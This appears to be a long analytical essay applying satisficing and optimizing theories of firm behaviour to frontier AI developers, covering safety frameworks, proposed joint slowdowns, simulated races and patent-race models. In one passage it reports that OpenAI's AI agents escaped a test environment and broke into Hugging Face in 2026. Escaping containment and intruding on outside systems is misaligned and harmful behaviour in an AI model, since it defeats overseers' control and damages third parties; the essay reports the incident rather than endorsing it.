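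| Early-trial results | Unfamiliar diseases | Bought or licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken into account | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| Well above target | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Also poor | +0.8 | No clear change |

Success on the lesser goal thus reversed the response to a shortfall on the main one. The total number of new candidates, which normally rose after such a shortfall, also no longer rose significantly. Keil and colleagues argue that buying a drug from outside or entering an unfamiliar field looks like an admission that the company's own skills are not good enough, and that managers who can point to a success elsewhere would rather avoid that admission.

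The size of the effect on outside candidates is doubtful, since a company that brings in 0.36 candidates a year cannot bring in 1.2 fewer. A company that does well in early trials also has plenty of its own candidates, so it may buy fewer simply because it needs fewer. When Keil and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates at each stage, the estimate for unfamiliar diseases held up, but the one for outside candidates fell by more than half. A full pipeline may therefore explain a good part of the drop in buying, but not the retreat to familiar diseases.

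An AI developer that lags on capability but does well on safety tests could judge itself by its safety results and keep refining its current design. Its good safety record would then make it less likely to try a risky new line of research, because it was satisfied with its performance rather than because it was cautious.

### What a safety target is

An airline can measure safety by counting crashes, but an AI developer has to decide for itself what counts as safe enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, tries to define this for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. These are absolute targets because whether a model reaches them depends on its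 own capabilities, not on those of other companies' models.

Such a target can require substantial resources. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI accepted this overhead in a year when it was missing sales targets, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms always put a commercial shortfall first. But it had also just had a serious accident that summer, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI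 paused some of its development work afterward.

One clause of the 2025 framework turns the absolute target into a social one. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the updated framework came out.

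Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI requires 80. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with safeguards of 50, the clause would let OpenAI go down to 51. If every developer had the same clause and judged its rivals correctly, low standards would spread, but nobody could use the clause to go below the least careful company.

This changes if each company overrates its own safeguards by, say, 5 points. OpenAI could drop to 46 while believing it was at 51, and the rival could respond by dropping to 42 while believing it was at 47. OpenAI's promise to share information that supports its claim should make this harder, as long as outsiders can check the information.

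The clause is also more useful to a company that is behind than to the leader. The first company to reach a dangerous capability can't cite a rival's release, so it has to meet its own standard in full. A company that reaches the capability six months later may be able to cite one. A developer could therefore have a lower safety target because it is behind, even if its managers' attitude to risk has not changed.

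An optimizing company could defend such a clause for misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, safeguards on the company's own model prevent fewer crimes for the same effort. The argument fails for harm that a model causes by itself, because a rival's failure to control its agents doesn't make OpenAI's agents any safer.

Since May 2026, OpenAI has also had the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its deployment rule bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds enough safeguards, with no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework as well, but by August it was rewriting it. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level. The revision may well make the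 rules stricter, but a company can change a safety target it wrote itself, whereas it cannot set its own place on a leaderboard.

A target also needs someone in the coalition to defend it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If people who are also responsible for release dates had taken over the work, the written thresholds could have stayed the same while fewer people had a reason to insist on them.

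### Calls for a shared slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI research everywhere at once. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Within 24 hours, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that AI should slow down, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

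The behavioral theory gives a reason why companies might agree to slow down together when none would do so alone. Suppose a developer has 64 points, its rivals average 66, and each company would gain 8 points in the next six months at its normal pace or 3 if it slowed down. Slowing down alone would widen the developer's gap from 2 points to 7, but the gap would stay at 2 if every company slowed down.

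| Who slows down | Developer | Rivals' average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 74 | 2 |
| Everyone | 67 | 69 | 2 |
| Only this developer | 67 | 74 | 7 |

A shared slowdown leaves the shortfall at 2, so it gives managers no new reason to search. But it doesn't remove the existing shortfall, and a developer that aims for first place remains just as far from it. The leader could also fall short of its own target. With 72 points and a target of 5% more, it needs 75.6, but at the slower pace it reaches only 75.

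Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Optimizing firms would be tempted to break an agreement to slow down even if the others kept it, because a secret lead could be worth a great deal. A satisficing firm doesn't look for such opportunities once it has met its targets, so an agreement among satisficing firms should be easier to keep. But it could also collapse faster, because one company that breaks it raises the social aspiration of all the others, and they begin to search.

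Companies would therefore need a way to check on one another, and Amodei's evaluators would help. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested coordinating around perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

Critics doubted the motives behind these appeals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and a leader gains the most if everyone stays in place. This doesn't explain why Google's leaders agreed in a month when their best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. But agreeing in public is easy. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, remarked that technology companies have often said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Amodei replied in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part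 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

Meanwhile, research at Anthropic was speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace of research had doubled by October, mostly because the company was using AI to automate the work. METR was unsure of the figure and gave a range from a 30% increase to a tripling. Cyert and March would expect this of any large firm, because the chief executive's appeal and the research teams' targets are separate goals that nobody has to reconcile until they conflict. It could also be read as hypocrisy, though Amodei could reply that he had asked for a joint slowdown and none had begun. Anthropic did not let METR examine how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That information would have been the best evidence of what the coalition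 had actually agreed.

### Revenue targets during a slowdown

The argument for a shared slowdown assumes that developers compare themselves with one another, but they may also have sales targets, which don't fall just because everyone's models improve more slowly. Suppose a developer has planned for sales of $70 billion next year. At full speed, new capabilities would bring in enough new customers to raise sales to $72 billion. If all developers slow down, it sells $62 billion. It keeps its rank and market share, but it is $8 billion short of its target, so its managers start to look for remedies, including leaving the agreement to slow down.

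By the time of these appeals, developers had made large promises. Karpf cites Anthropic's estimate of a market worth $30 trillion, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing. The delay would at least postpone OpenAI having to answer to public shareholders for its sales.

A slowdown might not reduce sales at first, because research and customers compete for the same chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and move some of it away from capabilities research. In their example, the share used for that research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. A developer whose customers are waiting for capacity could then sell more. The gain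 depends on whether customers still want the current models at current prices. Chinese developers outside the agreement would keep improving their models. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, argued in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

A revenue target can also adapt. Liu and colleagues estimated that a historical target moves 30% of the way toward the latest result each period among Chinese manufacturers. If a developer's target adapted at that rate each year and its sales stayed at $62 billion, the shortfall of $8 billion would shrink to $5.6 billion after one year and $3.9 billion after two, so the temptation to leave the agreement would be strongest at the beginning. Rent and interest don't adjust in this way. A developer that signed a 15-year lease on a data center because it expected $70 billion of sales owes the same amount every year,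 and if the shortfall leaves it unable to pay, it may not survive.

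## Simulated races between firms that follow targets

When a developer responds to falling short of its target, its new results change its rivals' targets too. A rule that works for one firm can therefore have unexpected effects when several firms follow it at once. Researchers usually study this with simulations in which each firm applies a simple rule for many rounds, but a case with two firms and a few rounds can be worked out by hand.

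### A race worked by hand

Suppose one firm has 12 points and its rival has 10. In each round, each firm takes either a safe step, which adds 1 point, or a risky step, which has a 30% chance of adding 3 points and otherwise adds nothing, for an average of 0.9. The firm that is behind takes the risky step, and the firm that is ahead takes the safe one. If they are level, both take the safe step.

After one round the leader has 13 points. The laggard has 13 with probability 0.3 and 10 with probability 0.7, so the gap is 0 or 3. If the gap is 3, a successful gamble narrows it to 1 and a failed one widens it to 4. If the gap is 1, a success puts the laggard one point ahead, and the former leader starts to gamble instead.

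| Size of the gap | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 39% |
| 1 | 0 | 21% | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 4% |
| 3 | 70% | 0 | 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 0 | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 34% | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24% |

If both firms had played safe, the gap would still be 2 points. Gambling gives the laggard a 39% chance of being level after four rounds, but also a 24% chance of being 6 points behind, and it raises the average gap to about 2.5. An optimizing laggard that cared only about catching up would make the same moves, since the safe step can never close the gap.

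This laggard never lowers its target. Suppose instead that it starts with a target of 13, the score the leader is about to reach, and after each round moves the target halfway toward its own latest score. It takes the safe step whenever that would reach the target. In the first round it gambles, because a safe step would bring it only to 11. If the gamble fails, the target drops to 11.5, which a safe step still can't reach, so it gambles again. If that fails too, the target drops to 10.75. A safe step to 11 now meets the target, and the laggard plays safe from then on, 4 points behind.

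The laggard also stops gambling if a gamble succeeds. A success in the first round brings it level with the leader. If it fails and then succeeds, it has 13 points to the leader's 14, but its target is only 12.25, so it plays safe and stays one point behind. All gambling therefore stops after two rounds, with a permanent gap of 0 points (a 30% chance), 1 point (21%) or 4 points (49%). If the target moved only 30% of the way each round, as Liu and colleagues estimated for Chinese manufacturers, the laggard would have to fail four times before it played safe, and would then be 6 points behind.

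The race cools because this laggard adjusts its target to its own results. If rivals' results made up 80% of its target, the target after two failures would be 0.2 × 10.75 + 0.8 × 14 = 13.35, and the laggard would keep gambling. AI developers seem to compare themselves with their best rivals, so their race should cool less easily than one between firms that compare themselves mainly with their own past results.

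DellaVigna and LiCalzi (2001), in *Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world*, proved a more general result for a single decision maker who repeatedly picks, from a list of gambles, the one most likely to meet a target. The target follows the average of past payoffs. In the long run, the person settles on the gamble with the highest average payoff, as a risk-neutral optimizer would. The person still prefers risk, however, whenever the available gambles look likely to miss the target.

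The proof requires payoffs that are symmetric around their average, and the risky step's payoffs are not. If the risky step succeeded 40% of the time, it would add 1.2 points on average, more than the safe step. The laggard with the adapting target would still give it up after two failures and never try it again. Research projects that usually fail but occasionally produce very large gains are a lot like the risky step, so firms that adapt their targets may abandon such projects too early.

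### Competing for first place

The hand-worked race has only two firms, and the number of rivals matters. In an early simulation study, *A model of adaptive organizational search*, Levinthal and March (1981) distinguished between refining an existing technology and inventing a new one. In *Exploration and exploitation*, March (1991) argued that firms tend to drift toward refinement because its returns are quicker and more certain. He also showed that competition for first place can push them toward invention.

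In March's model, each firm's result is a random draw from a bell curve, and the firm with the highest result wins. All the firms except one have the same average and spread. March calculated when that one firm wins more often than an equal share (one time in eleven if it has ten rivals). With a single rival, only the average matters. As the number of rivals grows, the spread matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant.

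The table applies this model to a firm that chooses an unusual method. The firm's results are on average half a standard deviation worse than its rivals' but vary twice as much.

| Number of rivals | Equal share of wins | This firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 31% |
| 5 | 17% | 22% |
| 10 | 9% | 16% |

This method slightly lowers a developer's chances if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can win, since each then has two rivals, but raises its chances if Meta, SpaceX and a Chinese developer can also win, since each then has five. It is therefore hard to say whether a race among frontier developers rewards long shots without first deciding how many developers could win.

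March expected weaker firms to be the first to accept lower average performance for a better chance of an exceptional result. Stronger firms would then have to follow, and ability and effort would matter less and less. But when the goal is to avoid last place, a firm with many rivals does best by being reliable. A developer whose investors will drop whoever finishes last should therefore favor reliable results over risky ones.

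The firms in this model choose high-risk projects because finishing first is rewarded, even though none of them has missed a target. So rivalry can produce the risk-taking that the behavioral theory predicts without the psychology that the theory uses to explain it.

### When a better method is hard to reach

In March's model, firms can choose their odds directly. Real firms usually have to move from one method to another through a series of changes, some of which make things worse at first. Zeijen and colleagues simulated 100 firms under this constraint. Each firm makes yes-or-no choices whose effects depend on one another, and it can change only one choice at a time.

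Every firm has an aspiration level and a survival point, both of which are ranks among the firms. For example, a firm may aim for the top quarter and refuse any change that would put it in the bottom quarter. A firm that has reached its aspiration level makes no change. A firm below that level considers every change it could make. If any of them would bring it up to its aspiration level, it picks one of those at random. If none would, it picks at random among the changes that keep it above its survival point, even if its performance falls.

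When all firms used the same ranks, the aspiration level mattered most in the short run and the survival point in the long run. Populations with very low survival points did best in the end, provided that firms aimed to beat at least about 40% of the others. These firms could accept a temporary decline and so abandon methods that small changes could no longer improve. Zeijen and colleagues give the example of BlackBerry, which added a clickable screen and an app store after the iPhone appeared but would not give up its physical keyboard.

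The results changed when firms had different target ranks and the weakest risked being forced out. The firms that did best then were those that aimed for the top quarter and would not accept falling into the bottom quarter. Firms did considerably worse when they all used these targets. A developer that copies the leader's attitude to risk may therefore be disappointed, because the outcome also depends on what other developers do.

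A higher target doesn't necessarily make firms try more things. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* describes a choice between two options with unknown payoffs. One pays anything from 0.5 to 1.5 and the other anything from 0 to 1. A firm that counts only payoffs of at least 1 as a success succeeds half the time with the better option and never with the worse one, so it soon learns to stick with the better one. With a target of 0.75, it succeeds 75% of the time with the better option and 25% with the worse one, so the difference is less obvious and it keeps trying both. In laboratory experiments, people with the higher target explored less and recovered more slowly when the payoffs suddenly changed. This counts against the simple idea that a developer aiming for first place will experiment the most.

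### Firms that revise their research budgets

In the 1970s and 1980s, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built evolutionary models of industries. Firms in these models follow routines, such as spending a fixed share of their capital on research, rather than calculating the best policy. Research gives a firm a random chance of discovering a better technique or copying another firm's. Profitable firms grow and unprofitable ones shrink, so successful routines spread. In the earlier models, a firm never changes its research policy, however badly it does.

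In *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes* (1983; journal version 1984), Winter allowed firms to change how much they spend on research. Each firm compares its recent returns with the industry average. If its returns are below average, it has a 50% chance each quarter of revising its spending, by moving one-sixth of the way toward what the industry spends and adding a random amount.

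Suppose a firm performing below average spends 1% of its sales on research aimed at new techniques, while the industry spends 4%. The rule raises the firm's share to 1.5% on average, but the random part has a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, so the firm will cut its research about a third of the time. A shortfall makes Winter's firms change their policy, and imitation makes them more alike, but neither makes them particularly bold. A firm that spends more than the industry average will tend to spend less after a bad year.

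Winter ran the model for 40 simulated years under two sets of conditions. In one, most new ideas came from outside the industry, and a newcomer with a good idea could match or beat established firms straight away. Research into new techniques fell from about 2.8% of sales to 1.5%, and newcomers introduced twice as many innovations as established firms. A company that once had more than half of the market ended with 16%.

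In the other case, firms built on their own earlier techniques. Research spending rose to 4.4% of sales, and established firms introduced almost 23 innovations for every one by a newcomer. The leader ended with 39% of the market, and the third-largest firm did no research.

Firms responded to unsatisfactory returns by the same rule in both cases, so the rule alone doesn't determine whether competition raises or lowers research spending. Frontier AI has features of both sets of conditions, since developers build on their own models but also use published ideas and can study open-weight models. Winter described only one run for each set of conditions and offered them as illustrations. Because chance plays such a large part in the model, another run could look quite different.

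### How firms that want average profits can end up colluding

Dixon (2000) proved in *Keeping up with the Joneses* that, under certain conditions, firms that search whenever they fall below average make a race less intense, contrary to what one would expect.

His economy consists of many separate markets, each with two firms. In the simplest version, a firm either cooperates with its rival, for instance by keeping prices high, or competes. Each firm earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both compete. If only one competes, it can earn 3 while the other earns nothing. A profit-maximizing firm would always compete, since that earns more whatever its rival does.

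Dixon's firms compare their profits with the economy-wide average. A firm that earns at least the average carries on, and one that earns less tries something else. Suppose a firm earning less than the average picks between competing and cooperating by tossing a coin. In a typical run with 64 markets, the numbers would change as follows.

| Round | Both cooperate | One competes | Both compete |
|---|---|---|---|
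| Start | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 1 | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 22 | 17 |

Average profit at the start is 1.5. Firms in the first column earn 2 and have no reason to change. Where both firms compete, each earns only 1 and tosses a coin, and a quarter of these pairs end up cooperating. Where only one competes, the other earns nothing, tosses a coin, and begins to compete half the time. When it does, both firms earn less than the average and start to search.

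The number of markets where both firms cooperate can therefore rise but never fall, because average profit can't exceed 2. Eventually almost every market is cooperative. A firm that takes advantage of its rival does well for a while, but it loses that advantage when the rival searches for something better, even though the rival isn't trying to punish it. In a more detailed simulation, where each firm chose among 21 levels of output, average profit also reached the collusive level. It sometimes fell sharply along the way, when the average rose above the profits of a large group of firms and they all began to experiment at once.

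For two AI developers, cooperating could mean doing research more slowly or testing models for longer. By Dixon's reasoning, they could both end up slowing down without an agreement or outside evaluators, and even without realizing they were cooperating. This is a serious counterexample to the idea that chasing a social target must speed up a race, but several of its conditions are doubtful in AI.

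The most important condition is that firms compare themselves with the whole economy. If the two firms in a market compared themselves only with each other, two that competed would each earn exactly the pair's average profit and have no reason to change. Dixon contrasts his result with a 1997 model by Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which firms in a single market copy their most successful rival. More aggressive firms outperform their rivals in that model, so all firms become more aggressive until the market is fully competitive. AI developers that watch the same leaderboards resemble Vega-Redondo's firms more than Dixon's.

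Investors compare AI developers with other companies, and Dixon sees pressure from the capital market as the reason firms need average profits. A developer that loses billions of dollars a quarter is well below that standard. If its investors insisted on normal profits, it would have to try something else, and spending less on the race would be an obvious option. As long as investors keep funding its losses in the hope of a huge prize, this pressure is weak.

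Dixon's result also depends on the size of the prize, because it requires that no unequal outcome give the two firms more in total than cooperation does. If the payoff for competing alone rises from 3 to 6, the total becomes 6, compared with 4 when both cooperate. Even cooperating firms may then earn less than average, and in the long run only one market in eight is cooperative at any time. A race that gave the winner a lasting monopoly could have this effect. If racing mostly moves customers from one developer to another and doubles research spending, the two earn more in total when both slow down, so Dixon's condition holds.

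Dixon's result also requires firms to be content with average profits. He notes that it fails if they aspire to the highest profit any firm has ever earned. It also fails if one firm in each pair is less efficient but still insists on average profits, since that firm falls short even when both cooperate. For the result to hold, a developer with fewer chips would have to accept a somewhat lower target.

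Finally, firms that fall short of their targets have to try cooperating occasionally. If they always respond by competing harder, cooperative markets never gain any members. Cyert and March's account of search suggests they might, because a company that has just lost first place will look for ways to go faster and is unlikely to consider slowing down. Dixon shows that even rare experiments or mistakes are enough in the long run, but that may take a very long time, and a race with a finish line could easily end first. With 21 levels of output, for example, two firms choosing at random have a one in 441 chance of hitting the collusive pair.

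Firms that copy successful rivals can still end up cooperating. In *Cooperation through Imitation*, Bergin and Bernhardt (2006) studied players who judge each action by its average past results, which gives the harm from aggressive moves time to show up. Imitation would therefore favor cooperation among developers that judged their strategies over several years, but probably not among those that reacted to each week's ranking.

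### Whether competition eliminates firms that do not optimize

Alchian's argument implies that none of these rules would last, because markets would remove the firms that followed poor ones. Dixon's model challenges this argument because it relies on the same kind of selection but reaches a different result. When two firms share a market, each firm's profit depends on what both do, so pressure for profits selects pairs of strategies. The pairs that last are those in which both firms cooperate. Selection therefore doesn't produce individual optimizers, since either firm could earn more in the short run by competing.

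A research race is more complicated because the winner may take almost everything. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) tests the common assumption that such races leave only risk takers. In its model, every player inherits a choice of gamble. Players in each generation compete in many small groups, and only the player with the highest result in each group passes on their choice.

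Three of their gambles have the same average payoff:

- The safe option always pays 1.
- The moderate gamble pays 1.5 two-thirds of the time and otherwise nothing.
- The long shot pays 2.5 one-third of the time and otherwise 0.25.

In groups of two, the moderate gamble beats the safe option two times out of three. The safe option beats the long shot just as often, even though the winner takes all. The long shot beats the moderate gamble five times out of nine. Each policy tends to lose to one of the others, so when all three are in the population, there is no single best policy for competition to select.

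The long shot does better in larger groups. One player who chooses it against nine who play safe wins a third of the time, compared with an equal share of a tenth. If players can choose only between the long shot and the safe option, the long shot takes over the population in groups of five or more but doesn't spread in groups of three or fewer. As in March's model, the number of serious contenders among AI developers is close to the group size at which the outcome changes.

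In very large groups, selection favors the gamble with the best chance of an extreme success, even if its average result is poor. Suppose a safe option always yields 1, while a gamble yields 5 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.5. If one player in a group of 100 gambles and the rest choose the safe option, the gambler wins 10% of the time, ten times an equal share. The survivors of such a race may look as if they maximize their chance of winning, but not their average result.

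These results rely on luck averaging out over a huge number of separate contests. Dekel and Scotchmer also considered a single contest among all players, with occasional random changes in what players choose. If one gamble yields 1 or 2 with equal chances and another yields 0 or 2 with equal chances, the first is better. But in a large population somebody will almost always get 2, so the winner is a random one of the many players who did. The population therefore switches back and forth between the two gambles instead of settling on the better one.

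The race among frontier developers is much more like a single contest than thousands of small ones. Selection could still remove a developer whose methods had no chance of reaching the top, but it won't reliably remove one that responds to missed targets when an optimizer would not. The winner may have followed a worse rule than some of the developers it beat.

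## What optimizing race models predict for the firm behind

In the patent race models that economists have built since the late 1970s, firms optimize rather than try to meet a target. Each firm chooses how much research to do, and sometimes what kind. Economists solve the models for a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's plan is its best reply to the others' plans. A firm that is behind may quit, slow down, speed up or take bigger risks, depending mainly on how research works in the model and how much less the second-place firm earns than the winner.

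### How hard an optimizing laggard works

In the earliest race models, by Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980), a firm's chance of a discovery depends only on its current spending. If two developers spend the same amount this week, they have the same chance of a breakthrough, even if one spent twice as much over the past year. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, calls these races memoryless. No firm can be ahead in such a race, so the models make no predictions about firms that are behind. They may suit a search for a new idea that any laboratory could have next week, but not the training of ever larger AI models, which builds on earlier work.

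If experience does count, even a tiny lead can decide the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms whose chance of success grows with the time they have spent on research. The prize can support one firm but not two. Suppose that research loses money at first, and that a developer with an active rival can expect a profit only once it has four years of experience. One developer starts a month before the other. When it reaches four years, it will stay in the race whatever its rival does. The rival, still a month short, would lose money by continuing, so it would quit. Because both can foresee this from the start, the rival quits immediately rather than paying for the unprofitable years and leaving just before the profitable ones.

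The laggard quits even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the favorite. If it can overtake the leader, it has a reason to stay. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways it could overtake. Research may have several stages, so that a lucky discovery in the first stage puts the laggard ahead. Or firms may see each other's progress only after a delay, which lets the laggard catch up before the leader can respond. As the delay shrinks to zero, the laggard again quits at once.

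Both conditions seem to hold in AI. Google went from tenth place to first in less than two months in 2026, so overtaking is possible. Developers can see each other's models on the day of release, but not while they are still in training. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which rivals see what a company has built only after a delay. By Fudenberg and colleagues' reasoning, this secrecy helps keep laggards in the race.

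If the firm behind cannot overtake the leader, the leader can largely ignore it. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

Later models made progress uncertain. Suppose a prize of $10 billion goes to the first developer to make two breakthroughs, and one developer has already made its first. Until someone wins, each developer spends $1 billion a year and makes an average of one breakthrough a year. The leader has a three-in-four chance of winning. The table shows each developer's expected profit after the remaining research costs, and how much one more breakthrough would add to it.

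| Position | Expected profit | Gain from one more breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, one breakthrough ahead | $6.75 billion | $3.25 billion |
| Laggard, one breakthrough behind | $1.75 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Level, each needing one more | $4.5 billion | $5.5 billion |

In the two-stage race of Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), the leader works harder than the laggard because it has more to gain from its next breakthrough, which would win the prize and end its spending. The laggard's next breakthrough would only bring it level, and it would then have to pay for the rest of the race. If the laggard does catch up, both firms have much more to gain than before, so both work harder still. In the main model of Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader also makes more effort, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

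An optimizing laggard of this kind does less research because it is behind, whereas in Cyert and March's theory a shortfall leads the firm to do more. A different optimizing model also predicts more research from the laggard, so the direction of research spending alone can't distinguish the behavioral theory from optimization.

Doraszelski objected that in the earlier models a race is effectively over once somebody falls behind, while real laggards often fight back. When the chipmaker Transmeta introduced a chip that used very little power in 2000, for example, Intel promised a processor to match it the next year. In his own model, a firm's chance of a discovery at any moment, h, depends on its current research effort, u, and on its accumulated knowledge, z:

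h = λu + γz^ψ

The parameter λ is the weight on current effort, γ is the weight on past knowledge, and ψ determines whether each addition to knowledge counts for more or less than the last. A firm with a lot of knowledge may make the discovery even if it works less. It also gains less from winning today because it will probably win later anyway. The leader therefore eases off, and the laggard eventually works harder. The laggard may still work less than the leader early on if knowledge becomes more productive as it accumulates (ψ above 1).

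If γ is zero, the model reduces to a memoryless race. Optimizing firms can thus respond to falling behind by doing more research, less research or none. Nobody has measured λ, γ or ψ for AI developers.

### When a gamble is the best choice

A laggard also chooses how risky its research will be. Suppose it is 1 point behind and its progress relative to the leader follows a bell curve with an average of zero. Its chance of overtaking is

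P = 1 − Φ(g/s)

where g is the gap, s is the standard deviation of its project, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it has to do two standard deviations better than average, which has a probability of 0.023. With a standard deviation of 2, it needs only half a standard deviation, and the probability is 0.309. The table gives the chance of being ahead afterwards for firms in different positions.

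| Position before the project | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point behind | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point ahead | 97.7% | 69.1% |

The laggard should choose the risky project and the leader the safe one. The laggard should do so even if the risky project has a much worse average. If that project lost 3 points on average, the laggard would need a result 4 points above that average. This is two standard deviations, the same as with the safe project, so its chance of coming first would be the same. With any smaller average loss, the risky project is the better choice for a laggard that cares only about being first.

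The advice changes if second place is worth something. If each point added the same profit, the two projects would be equally good whenever their averages were equal, and a project that lost 3 points on average would be a bad choice.

This reasoning also applies to a long race. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) derives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), profits rise with a firm's lead but have an upper and a lower limit. A firm far behind is near the lower limit, so another setback barely reduces its profits, while a firm far ahead has little left to gain. Patient firms therefore gamble when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both firms gamble when neither is far ahead, and a dominant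 firm soon emerges. Two AI developers with nearly equal scores could therefore both be optimizing when they take risks.

Some refinements complicate the prediction. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* found that an intermediate amount of risk is sometimes best. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the follower invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose the riskier path, so its spending would be a misleading measure of its boldness.

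The laggard can also gain by taking a different research path from the leader. In Cabral's *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (2000), two firms choose between two paths each period, and firms on the same path succeed or fail together. Suppose path A works 60% of the time and path B 50%. If the leader takes A and the laggard copies it, the gap stays the same. If the laggard takes B, it has a 20% chance of closing the gap by one step and a 30% chance of falling another step behind. On average it falls further behind, but only B gives it a chance to catch up. The leader would rather copy the laggard, so each firm has to choose unpredictably, and the leader chooses the better path more often.

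A lagging firm that tries an unpromising training method may therefore be choosing optimally. Cabral proved the result for two firms, with one far ahead and the paths almost equally promising. If one path is much better, both firms take it. He compared the race to sailing, where the leading boat can shadow a single pursuer but has no such simple strategy against a fleet. A race among three or more AI developers is more like a fleet race.

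Chang Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) added the option of quitting. Two firms pay to stay in a race that only the firm currently in front can win. Each can progress steadily or choose a risky move. The laggard always chooses the risky move, however low its average return, until the gap reaches a certain size, and then it quits. It holds out longer if the prize is larger relative to the costs. The leader plays safe if the risky move has a lower average return than steady progress. If the average return is somewhat higher, the leader gambles only when its lead is already large, to push the laggard out.

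In the low-return case, a firm's behavior changes abruptly at the point where it is level with its rival. A developer whose target is the leader's score would change its behavior at the same point, so a sudden change there does not favor the behavioral theory over the optimizing model. A change at the firm's own past score or at the industry average would be better evidence for the behavioral theory. In other optimizing models, the change comes at a different point. In *Two Ways to the Top*, ordinary research becomes more expensive as a firm falls further behind, but the cost of a "crazy" technology with a low chance of success stays the same, so the follower switches to the crazy technology when the gap is large enough.

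An optimizing firm therefore also gambles when it is behind. We can learn very little about which theory describes a lagging developer from seeing it take a long shot.

### Speed and safety in AI race models

Models of AI races replace the choice between research projects with a choice between speed and safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) provided the starting point. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes another team's success, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

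If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = c / (e(n − 1) + 1)

up to the maximum of 1. With five teams and an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with a capability of 1 chooses 0.2. The weaker team cuts safety more, although it doesn't know its rank and has no target to miss. It is unlikely to win, so it rarely has to live with the extra risk, while lower safety improves its chance of winning.

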